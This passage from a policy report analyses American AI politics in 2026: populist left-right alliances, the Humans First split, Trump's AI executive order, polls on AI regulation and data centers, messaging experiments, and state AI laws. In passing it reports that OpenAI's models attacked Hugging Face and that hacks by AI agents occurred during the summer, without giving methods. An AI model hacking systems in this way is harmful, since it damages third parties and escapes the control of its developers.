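| Mandatory testing of American models | Compatible | Compatible, but the quarantine comes first | Yes |
| Government approval before release | A new department decides | The president acts | Yes in principle, but not on who decides |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Compatible | Compatible | Yes |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Compatible | Central | Yes |
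| Limits on chip exports | China could end them by adopting similar rules | Permanent | In part |
| Pause in American development | Central, preferably with China | Hard to defend unless China is already cut off | Doubtful |
| Inspections or research agreed with China | Central | Contrary to the quarantine | No |

The remaining measures are mostly domestic and overlap closely with the testing bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The order of events may still matter, because if Bannon's supporters insist on isolating China first, they can postpone domestic rules until China is fully isolated.

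That is roughly what had happened by early December. The government had begun the first half of Bannon's program with the November chip rule and the export limits proposed for the defense bill, but neither Congress nor the president had made testing compulsory.

### How Humans First divided

Humans First, which organized the May letter, began as an attempt to unite the left and right in one organization. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces it to talks in 2025 between Joe Allen, who worked on Bannon's program, and leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Two people from the center incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center lent it money. It launched publicly in March with a left coalition led by the progressive organizer Alexander McCoy and a right coalition led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who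 had helped organize the Trump rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

Humans First lasted about a month as a joint left-right group. In April it became a purely conservative organization chaired by Kremer, and the left coalition began to form a separate group. "Our lexicon is different," Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). She told Transformer that supporters have to trust a movement's leaders, and that her side and the left disagreed about Trump himself. McCoy has since left. Allen, who had wanted a home for people without a party, left because of the split.

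Transformer attributes the split partly to outside pressure. Investors and activists who oppose AI regulation had accused the group of being a front for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety work. A foundation backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses. Kremer denies taking money from Moskovitz, but the group had not repaid the center's loan when Transformer interviewed her, and she would not reveal its size.

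The accusations continued after the group became conservative. In *Fake MAGA?*, the Daily Wire's Hank Berrien accused it of using a left-wing network to set up its protests. The Bull Moose Project, which had supported Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar's antitrust bill, published an attack on effective altruists for hiring Republicans as "cover". Right-wing populists can evidently distrust one another's funders even when they share a hostility to the technology companies.

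Protesters seem to care less. Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and critics of both parties at a small demonstration against a data center in New Jersey, and few of them knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. They could cooperate more easily because they only wanted to stop one data center and did not need to agree on a text, a president or a list of donors.

### What conservatives changed in the 2026 order

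The letter from Trump's allies appeared on May 18, three days before the president planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The letter asked for compulsory testing and approval, but the draft order required neither. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority and still did not survive "a few last-minute calls". Trump canceled the signing hours beforehand, after his adviser David Sacks and some technology executives objected. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation.

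He signed an order on June 2. Its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identified two notable differences:

- The government would have early access to a model for up to 30 days instead of up to 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14.
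- The secretary of commerce joined the officials whom the agencies had to consult.

The first change went against what the letter's signers wanted, and the second did little to help them. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and a voluntary framework while others pushed for compulsory tests (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is also narrower than the phrase "AI oversight" suggests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers by their hacking ability, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The 30 days are a maximum, and they end with the model's release to selected partners, which may come before its public release.

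Kremer nevertheless claimed the order as a win. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, credits a backlash from Trump's base with changing an executive order, but dates that change to 2025. Perhaps the May letter helped revive the 2026 order after the canceled signing, since Trump could have dropped it. No published account shows this, and the known changes to the text favored the industry.

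Conservatives also disagreed about what to ask for. The Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute praised the order because its testing was voluntary (Mahmood 2026, *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*). Trump could therefore satisfy one part of his base without giving Bannon's faction what it had asked for.

### Whether to build a movement

People who work on AI safety were already arguing about such alliances before these events. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht advised them and their funders to avoid mass organizing. He expected that founders would be unable to steer a popular movement, because most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or inequality rather than loss of control of AI. He also thought the movement would get stuck on crude demands. Experts can revise their proposals as the technology changes, but members of a movement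 may see that as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

Events have mostly supported him on these points. He gave a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations as an example of a demand that would age badly, and a year later Sanders and Casar used that number in their bill as the trigger for a pause. Humans First, which began as an AI safety project, has turned largely to protests against data centers. But the movement is still concerned about the danger from advanced systems. The Sanders-Casar bill is mainly about superintelligence, and Casar's proposal to ban superintelligence was popular at the assembly.

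Leicht also warned that money from safety funders would make genuine public anger look manufactured. Critics then accused the movement of "astroturfing", or faking grassroots support. By August conservative outlets were disavowing Humans First, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). It is unclear whether the accusation lost the movement any votes. Leicht's main example of authentic support was the defeat of the 2025 moratorium, yet advocacy groups had organized much of the opposition to it. They won anyway, perhaps because so many governors and state legislators had their own reasons to join them.

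He also feared that the public would blame serious researchers for the movement's excesses. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". But the summer's hacks more than restored any credibility the researchers lost in April. Five months after the attack, the Senate was negotiating over catastrophic risk, and Hawley invited the head of Apollo Research to testify about dangerous agents.

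The argument for building a movement starts with the claim that working without one has failed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes McCoy, then at Humans First, as saying that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized constituencies that turn up will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, favors taking "side roads" through children's safety and data centers. He said of colleagues who refuse to do so, "How's it going? You're stuck."

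Sherman's record makes him an awkward advocate for his own side. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. The episode is a strong example of the harm to experts that Leicht describes.

A more persuasive version of the case is that the experts no longer have a choice. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) describes a public that sees AI as an elite project, whatever its uses, and won't wait for specialists to approve its demands. This description has held up well, since Kremer, Sanders and local opponents of data centers have all organized people whom no safety group recruited. Leicht objects to funders and strategists organizing people, but not to people organizing themselves.

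The claim that expert advocacy without voters has failed is true so far of federal law, but advocacy with voters has not passed a federal safety law either. Congress came closest in September 2026, prompted by hacked websites and warnings from AI company employees, which neither side of the dispute had planned on.

Leicht suggested supporting narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as young people or artists. The bereaved parents fit that description, but the bill they helped to advance, the GUARD Act, is meant to protect users. Nobody has an equally obvious personal stake in testing a model before it causes a disaster, so relying on narrow groups could leave frontier AI regulation without a constituency.

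### The antimonopoly left's objection

A different criticism comes from people who distrust the companies as much as Sanders does. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect on the day of the assembly, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued that "mass panic" was the worst setting for making policy and that the government could use existing laws. They suspected that the companies' real reason for talking about slowing down could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money. They saw Dario Amodei's proposal that the largest developers coordinate their pace as the beginning of a cartel, and his remark that the public needed "a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money.

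Existing law does reach further than many senators implied, as Paul Ohm's testimony about civil cases confirmed two weeks later. But Ohm also found the hacking laws poorly suited to AI agents. The objection is weak for safety-relevant rules because most existing law applies only after someone has suffered harm, and no federal law cited in the debate requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. Trump's June order expressly avoids creating such a duty.

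The suspicion about money is harder to test. Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide after the companies' leaders called for a slower pace. The alarm therefore cost investors money at first, but a company short of cash might still welcome a slowdown that also bound its rivals. That motive would not apply to Coxon, who resigned. And because a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit, the motive has no bearing on whether OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

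Wimbish and Dayen made a stronger case about self-regulation. They noted signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body. Two weeks later those three companies and three others signed the unenforceable White House accord. The accord let the companies take part in writing their own rules and gave Congress a reason to wait, though it was not a cartel, since it set no prices or output.

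Left-wing populists have so far shared the suspicion but not accepted the conclusion. Ocasio-Cortez warns of an AI bubble and opposes a bailout, yet she sponsored the data-center moratorium. Elizabeth Warren, whose career is closest to the Prospect's antimonopoly tradition, endorsed a pause on advanced AI the day after the article appeared, Stan reported.

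## Surveys and experiments on voters

The dispute over whether to build a popular movement depends partly on what American voters think of AI and how much they care about it. Pollsters asked about both many times in 2026. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favored restraint on most questions, though the size of those majorities depended on the alternatives pollsters offered. Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns.

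### What 91% support for "guardrails" leaves open

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026, two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In response to the most widely quoted question, 74% said it was very important that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems, 17% thought it somewhat important, and 7% thought it unimportant (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

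Newsweek cited the combined figure of 91% in its article on the proposals for the new Congress, which ranged from a ban on superintelligence to much milder safeguards. A respondent who favored any of them could have said yes, as could one who agreed with Ted Cruz that federal rules should override state laws. The question did not specify who would set the guardrails, which models they would cover or what would happen to a company that ignored them, and the Senate talks stalled over details of that kind.

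Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. Support was only five points lower than when the question mentioned no drawback. But many respondents would not have seen slower development as a drawback. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

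More people would mind falling behind China. In the same poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Since 86% and 69% add up to 155%, at least 55% of the sample must have wanted both the standards and to stay ahead. The poll had no question about which they would give up. Mike Johnson and Cruz, who cite China as a reason for caution about regulation, can therefore appeal to people who say they support regulation.

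The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors safeguards, asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, to choose between policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by only 66% to 21%. They preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The first result partly reflects the wording, because the option of no regulation put all the responsibility on users, which few people would choose. The comparison with a ban is more informative, and suggests that Sanders and Greg Casar, whose bill would probably cover some models already on sale, have the support of only a minority of voters when a milder rule is available.

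Support for stopping AI development may have grown after the summer's hacks. In September, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported stopping development, compared with 21% who supported a ban in the institute's June poll, although Quinnipiac's proposal, a halt until someone has evaluated a system, was also milder than a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarized a September poll as showing that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

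Voters distinguish less than Congress does between testing a model and blocking it. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and that 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal left that authority out of their testing bill. The poll suggests that most of the public would still have supported them if they had included it, though calling a system "risky" takes for granted that people agree it is dangerous.

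### Where the parties agree and differ

Several polls break their results down by party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between September 24 and 28 by AP-NORC, a joint research center of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup ran a poll in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological position. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives the party figures for an AI Policy Institute question about government review.

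| Position | Source | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 64% | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 68% | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | Miami Herald | 68% | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| The government should keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 80% | 88% | 79% | 9 |

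A majority of Republicans took the cautious side each time. The parties differed more when judging the present situation than when considering a rule, perhaps because a Republican who says the government has done too little is criticizing a Republican president. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so its nine-point gap might widen if the question described a real bill.

AI regulation also seems to divide the parties less than regulation usually does. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters. When asked what worried them more about government regulation of business in general, 61% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats chose the same answer, a gap of 34 points. On a similar question about regulating AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same answer, a gap of nine points.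 The second dimension in the spatial model would look much like this among voters, but this could also be the normal pattern for a new subject on which the parties have not yet taken clear positions.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on both the safety aim and the distributional one, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans cared more than Democrats about growing the economy and competing with countries such as China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

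Worry about jobs is strong on both sides but stronger on the left. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65% of 2,058 adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, including 78% of liberals and 56% of conservatives. Among conservatives, 24% expected AI to create jobs.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked to compare two dangers, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A senator's preference for rules against AI-assisted weapons over rules against runaway agents is therefore consistent with public opinion.

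Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported on a May Fox News poll of registered voters. Nearly eight in ten thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Democrats and Republicans agreed on putting the public interest before innovation, but they split over coordinating with other countries, as Sanders and Steve Bannon do. Some of the Republicans who support domestic rules would probably not support a treaty with China.

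### How much voters care

These polls asked people about AI directly, but few voters name AI when asked for their main concerns. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as their most important issue and another 3% as their second. The cost of living was among the top two for 46%, and political corruption, a more traditional populist subject, for 29%.

*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), a September report for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that a higher share of Americans, 16%, considered AI a policy priority, compared with 60% for inflation and the cost of living. Navigator's respondents could name several priorities, so the two polls are hard to compare. The trend in Navigator's own polling is better evidence, with AI's share more than doubling from 7% in December 2025.

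Republican leaders could put off AI bills that most Republican voters say they want partly because those voters give AI regulation low priority. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But they may still choose candidates for other reasons. If a Republican likes Hawley's position but votes for whichever Republican is on the ballot, the party risks little by ignoring that position.

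It is also unclear whether either party would gain from the issue. Democrats led Republicans on AI by 42% to 29% in the same Quinnipiac poll. AP-NORC, polling in the same week, found almost no difference: 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. The results most likely differ because of the polls' wording. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which 13% did, so some of the Democratic lead probably came from people who trust neither party but picked one when asked.

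### Data centers near home

Voters have clearer views on data centers. Quinnipiac found that 65% opposed one in their community in March 2026 and 72% did in September. A Gallup poll in May put opposition at about seven in ten, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in September and found 11% in favor.

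| Opposed to a local data center | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll, September 2026 | 65% | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| Boudreau, September 2026 | 58% | 63% | 56% | 53% |

The University of Massachusetts survey offered a neutral answer, which 24% chose. Of those who took a side, about 86% were opposed. Navigator found that opposition had risen from 32% in December, an unusually fast change for a political question. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported in October that opposition extended to building more data centers in general.

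The reasons people give depend on whether the pollster suggests them. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* reported that in Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use. Navigator's respondents also put higher energy bills first, at 44%. The University of Massachusetts let people answer in their own words and sorted the answers with software. Only 10% mentioned bills and costs, while 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources and 15% mentioned land use and local disruption.

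Hawley's bill on electricity costs would therefore address a worry that most people recognize but fewer raise unprompted. A household that objects to the loss of farmland might still oppose a data center that paid all its own power costs. Only 13% wrote that they generally distrust AI and its industry. Jesse Rhodes, a co-director of the poll, concluded that opposition to data centers is not a stand-in for fear of AI. A legislator would be mistaken to count that opposition as support for testing frontier models.

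### Distrust of companies and populist attitudes

Distrust of the AI companies is widespread. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the Demand Progress poll, 70% did not trust the companies to give safety enough priority, including 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. In Verasight's poll, 43% said rules drafted by the industry would mainly serve the companies, while 9% said they would mainly serve the public. These answers suggest that many voters would share populists' suspicion of the White House accord.

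Distrust of one industry is different from populism. Political scientists usually measure populist attitudes by asking people how far they agree with statements such as that the people, and not politicians, should make the most important decisions. Someone can distrust OpenAI because of its commercial interest but trust Congress and federal scientists to regulate it. To learn whether populism itself makes people favor AI rules, a researcher would need to ask the same people about both and compare those with similar party loyalties and similar views of the companies.

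*UK AI Compass*, a British survey report, found that people who had voted for the governing Labour Party and since abandoned it were the voters most worried about AI. Those who had given up on the political system tended to move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, while those who thought someone could still fix it tended to move to the Greens. The survey's longer report, *UK Compass*, used YouGov data from 2,911 adults in December 2025. The pattern resembles the American alliance in that people with similar worries end up on opposite sides of politics. The survey does not show that AI caused anyone to switch parties, and trust in the system is only one part of populism.

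In the UMass poll, 42% of the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a local data center and 25% supported one, so they were more favorable than Republicans as a whole. If populist feeling on the right led directly to opposition, they should have been less favorable. Perhaps loyalty to Trump, who wants more data centers, outweighs their populism.

### What a party leader's endorsement might change

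That explanation fits earlier research on cues, the signals that voters take from politicians they trust. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told randomly chosen Americans that Trump supported a policy. Trump had made statements on both sides of many issues, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either a liberal or a conservative position to him. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction.

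Their study is famous for its findings on other subjects, but the same effect seems likely to apply to AI regulation, because most voters have thought little about the details. The guardrails question named no sponsor. If it had described a bill by Sanders that Trump opposed, Republican support would surely have been lower. An endorsement from Hawley or Bannon might restore some of the lost support, but measuring how much would require an experiment that varied the names on the same bill.

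Trump's influence has had limits so far. Most Republicans said AI was developing too fast in the AP-NORC poll that began ten days after he called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. However, people can worry about AI in general and still follow their party on a particular bill before Congress.

### Two experiments on frightening messages

Campaigners also disagree about which danger to talk about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased software. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits.

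The catastrophic headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. This is fairly good news for a left-right coalition, since its members can warn about superintelligence without weakening public concern for children or workers.

A voter can worry about two dangers at once, but a congressional committee can mark up only so many bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The usual complaint is that catastrophic risks draw attention away from present harms, but the opposite happened when Cruz put off his safety bill to concentrate on children.

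The Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, measured willingness to act. Its trial of March 2026 randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, again with a plan registered in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
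| Lost jobs | 58 |
| Damage to human relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the other harms against it. If so, a score of 14 would not mean that 14% of readers acted, and the index alone would not show how large the differences were in practice. More than a quarter of participants did take a real action by signing a petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act against harms already happening and harms to others they felt responsible for.

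The number of people in each group limits how finely the trial can rank the harms. Social Change Lab planned eight conditions in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that number, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly six percentage points between two groups. The gap between the environment and extinction groups may well be larger than that, but a ranking of harms with closer scores would be less reliable.

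Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found extinction the weakest message in a test with 1,063 respondents, though the strongest messages were about jobs and children. They suggest this is because people push away thoughts of their own death, find it hard to imagine a technology improving exponentially, and have nobody to rescue in a story where everyone dies. Hoes and Gilardi's result is weak evidence against the first reason, because their readers did take in the catastrophic headlines and became more worried.

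### Why people can worry more and still not act

Catastrophic messages raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment but did not raise willingness to act in the Social Change Lab's. Both results can be true, because a reader may finish an article about superintelligence more frightened than before and still see no reason to sign a petition if the danger seems distant or too large for a petition to affect. Another reader may worry only moderately about a polluted river but be more willing to act, because they know whom to blame and where the local meeting is.

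Job loss shows the same difference. It ranked second among worries about AI in a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, according to the essay, yet it scored only 58 in the British trial. The experiments also differed in that Hoes and Gilardi tested whether a catastrophic message changes concern at all, while the lab tested which message moves people most. Extinction could therefore rank last in the lab's trial and still have some effect.

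Environmental damage was the most mobilizing harm in the British trial, but it is one of the subjects on which Democrats and Republicans differ most when they say what AI policy should prioritize. An American left-right coalition that campaigned mainly on it might recruit many activists but lose its Republican members. Water and farmland may be exceptions, since people in both parties defend them locally. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment.

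The trial also doesn't show what happens after people sign up. The essay argues that public anger about nearer harms could create pressure that experts could turn into rules for frontier models, but it calls the overlap between the two "the least proven claim". The petition asked for AI regulation, so readers who were angry about the environment did support something broader. That is encouraging for the argument, but a general petition is as vague as the word "guardrails".

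### From voters to members of Congress

The British participants live under a different party system, and the essay's author writes that no representative American experiment has measured what moves people to act on AI. The ranking might differ in a country where electricity prices, gun massacres or religion shape what makes people angry. Hoes and Gilardi's result is easier to apply to the United States because their participants included Americans. Both experiments gave people a message that many would never have chosen to read, and neither showed them the industry's reply. An effect that appears minutes after reading may also fade before an election.

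Opinion also moves with events. The Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Quinnipiac, which asked a different question after the summer's hacks, found that 73% of Americans were worried about human survival. If a bill takes a year to pass, opinion may have changed between the time its sponsors tested their slogans and the time it reaches the floor.

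More importantly, a national sample does not resemble the few people who can stop a bill. A committee chair answers to one state, and first to its primary voters. Cruz won a six-year term in 2024, so a poll taken in 2026 gives him little reason to hurry. Members also hear from donors, party leaders and companies, all of whom care about details that most voters never see. The essay cites a study of nearly 1,800 policy questions in which the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, though those citizens often got what they wanted when richer people wanted it too.

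## State laws, data-center disputes and elections

Most state legislatures can pass a bill by a simple majority, and several have enacted the kinds of AI rules that Congress has only debated. Their records suggest which rules can pass without the Senate's 60-vote requirement, and who gets them passed.

### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Developers do not need official approval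 before releasing a model.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with provisions close to California's. The final law drops the ban, requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

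Populists did little of the work on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat best known for his housing legislation, wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill in 2024. He drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, has a degree in computer science and used to work at the data-analysis company Palantir. Both laws seem to be the work of specialists, since they mostly require plans and incident reports and don't address jobs or electricity bills.

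Republican support for state AI bills varied. California's Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8, nearly a party-line vote in a chamber with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1, with at most one Republican voting against it.

### Utah, Texas and the chatbot laws

The nearest Republican equivalent was a 2026 bill in Utah by Doug Fiefia, a state representative who had worked at Google. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The White House sent Utah legislators a memo calling the bill "unfixable", and it did not become law. Fiefia, like Bores, had a technical background, so his bill isn't evidence of populist influence either.

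Texas passed a broad AI law in 2025, with large majorities from both parties. Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, first proposed wide duties for companies that build or use high-risk systems but dropped most of them. The final law mainly bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or crime. A company that carelessly released a dangerous model would not have that intent, so the law does little to regulate frontier AI.

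Child-safety bills have had more success, but governors and legislators have limited them too. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks. He vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

### Florida's two AI bills

Florida offers the most useful comparison, because Governor Ron DeSantis backed one user-protection bill and one distributional bill in the same year. The first, SB 482, his "AI Bill of Rights", would have required parental consent before a companion chatbot could talk to a minor, according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026). Companies that failed to correct a violation within 45 days could have faced fines of $50,000. According to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*, the bill would also have restricted state contracts with certain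 AI vendors and some uses of AI-generated likenesses. It would not have required anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

The Florida Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026, and it died in the House nine days later (Florida Senate, 2026). Both opponents were Republicans. One of them, Erin Grall, had tried to make part of the bill stricter by requiring parents to opt in before schools could give their child an AI teaching tool (WUWF, 2026). The Senate passed a refiled version 37 to 1 in an April special session (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). The House again declined to take it up and worked on congressional redistricting instead (WPTV, *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*).

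Speaker Danny Perez, a Republican, said that the federal government should regulate AI, citing President Trump's December 2025 executive order. That is a weak reason for blocking this bill, since the preemption law proposed in the order would have exempted state laws on child safety. But Caputo reported that the administration had also contacted Perez directly to discourage the bill. One of the largest pro-AI super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had given $5 million to Byron Donalds, the Republican favored to succeed DeSantis. There is no evidence that the donation influenced the House. Legislators also objected because they had not worked out how companies could check ages without collecting more personal data.

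The second bill, SB 484, became law. It keeps utilities from charging other customers for the extra costs of large data centers, as Turner (2026) reported in *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*. It also preserves local governments' authority over land use, according to the Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026). The Senate passed it 31 to 6 and the House 92 to 16. Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) repeated a report that the House had rewritten the bill after talks with the White House. Don Gaetz, one of the bill's three named sponsors, had voted against the AI Bill of Rights.

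| Measure | Class | Carried by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety-relevant | Wiener (D) | Law, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety-relevant | Bores (D) and state senator Andrew Gounardes (D) | Law, December 2025, after the governor weakened it |
| Utah safety-plan bill | Safety-relevant and user-protection | Fiefia (R) | Failed after White House opposition |
| Texas AI law | Mostly user-protection | Capriglione (R) | Law, June 2025, after the sponsor narrowed it |
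| Florida AI Bill of Rights | User-protection | Tom Leek (R), with DeSantis | Passed the Senate twice; the House never voted |
| Florida data-center law | Distributional | Three Republican senators, with DeSantis | Law, May 2026 |

The two Florida bills had opposite outcomes under the same governor and legislature. The White House opposed the bill that would have restricted an AI product and apparently helped shape the one about who pays for electricity. This pattern matches what theories of regulation predict about which proposals advance, although two bills in one state are weak evidence.

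### The Maine moratorium

Maine came close to enacting the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers. LD 307, sponsored by Representative Melanie Sachs, a Democrat, would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. It would also have created a council to study electricity rates, the power grid and the environment. The House passed it 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, The Maine Monitor reported.

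Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24, 2026. In a letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she agreed that a moratorium was appropriate and said she would have signed one that exempted a single project, a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The developers said it would create 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Sachs disputed the claims about the project and said that some of its permits were for an earlier plan. Emails later showed that the developer had asked for local letters of support to give Mills "cover" (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*). Some of Jay's support was doubtless sincere, since the mill's closure had badly hurt the town.

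The Maine House voted 72 to 65 to override Governor Mills's veto of a statewide data-center moratorium, but fell 20 votes short of two-thirds. The Maine Wire (2026) reported that Republicans mostly supported the veto and Democrats mostly opposed it, with a few crossing over each way, so no left-right coalition formed in the legislature. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that Mills, who was running for the US Senate, had gone against nearly all her party's legislators.

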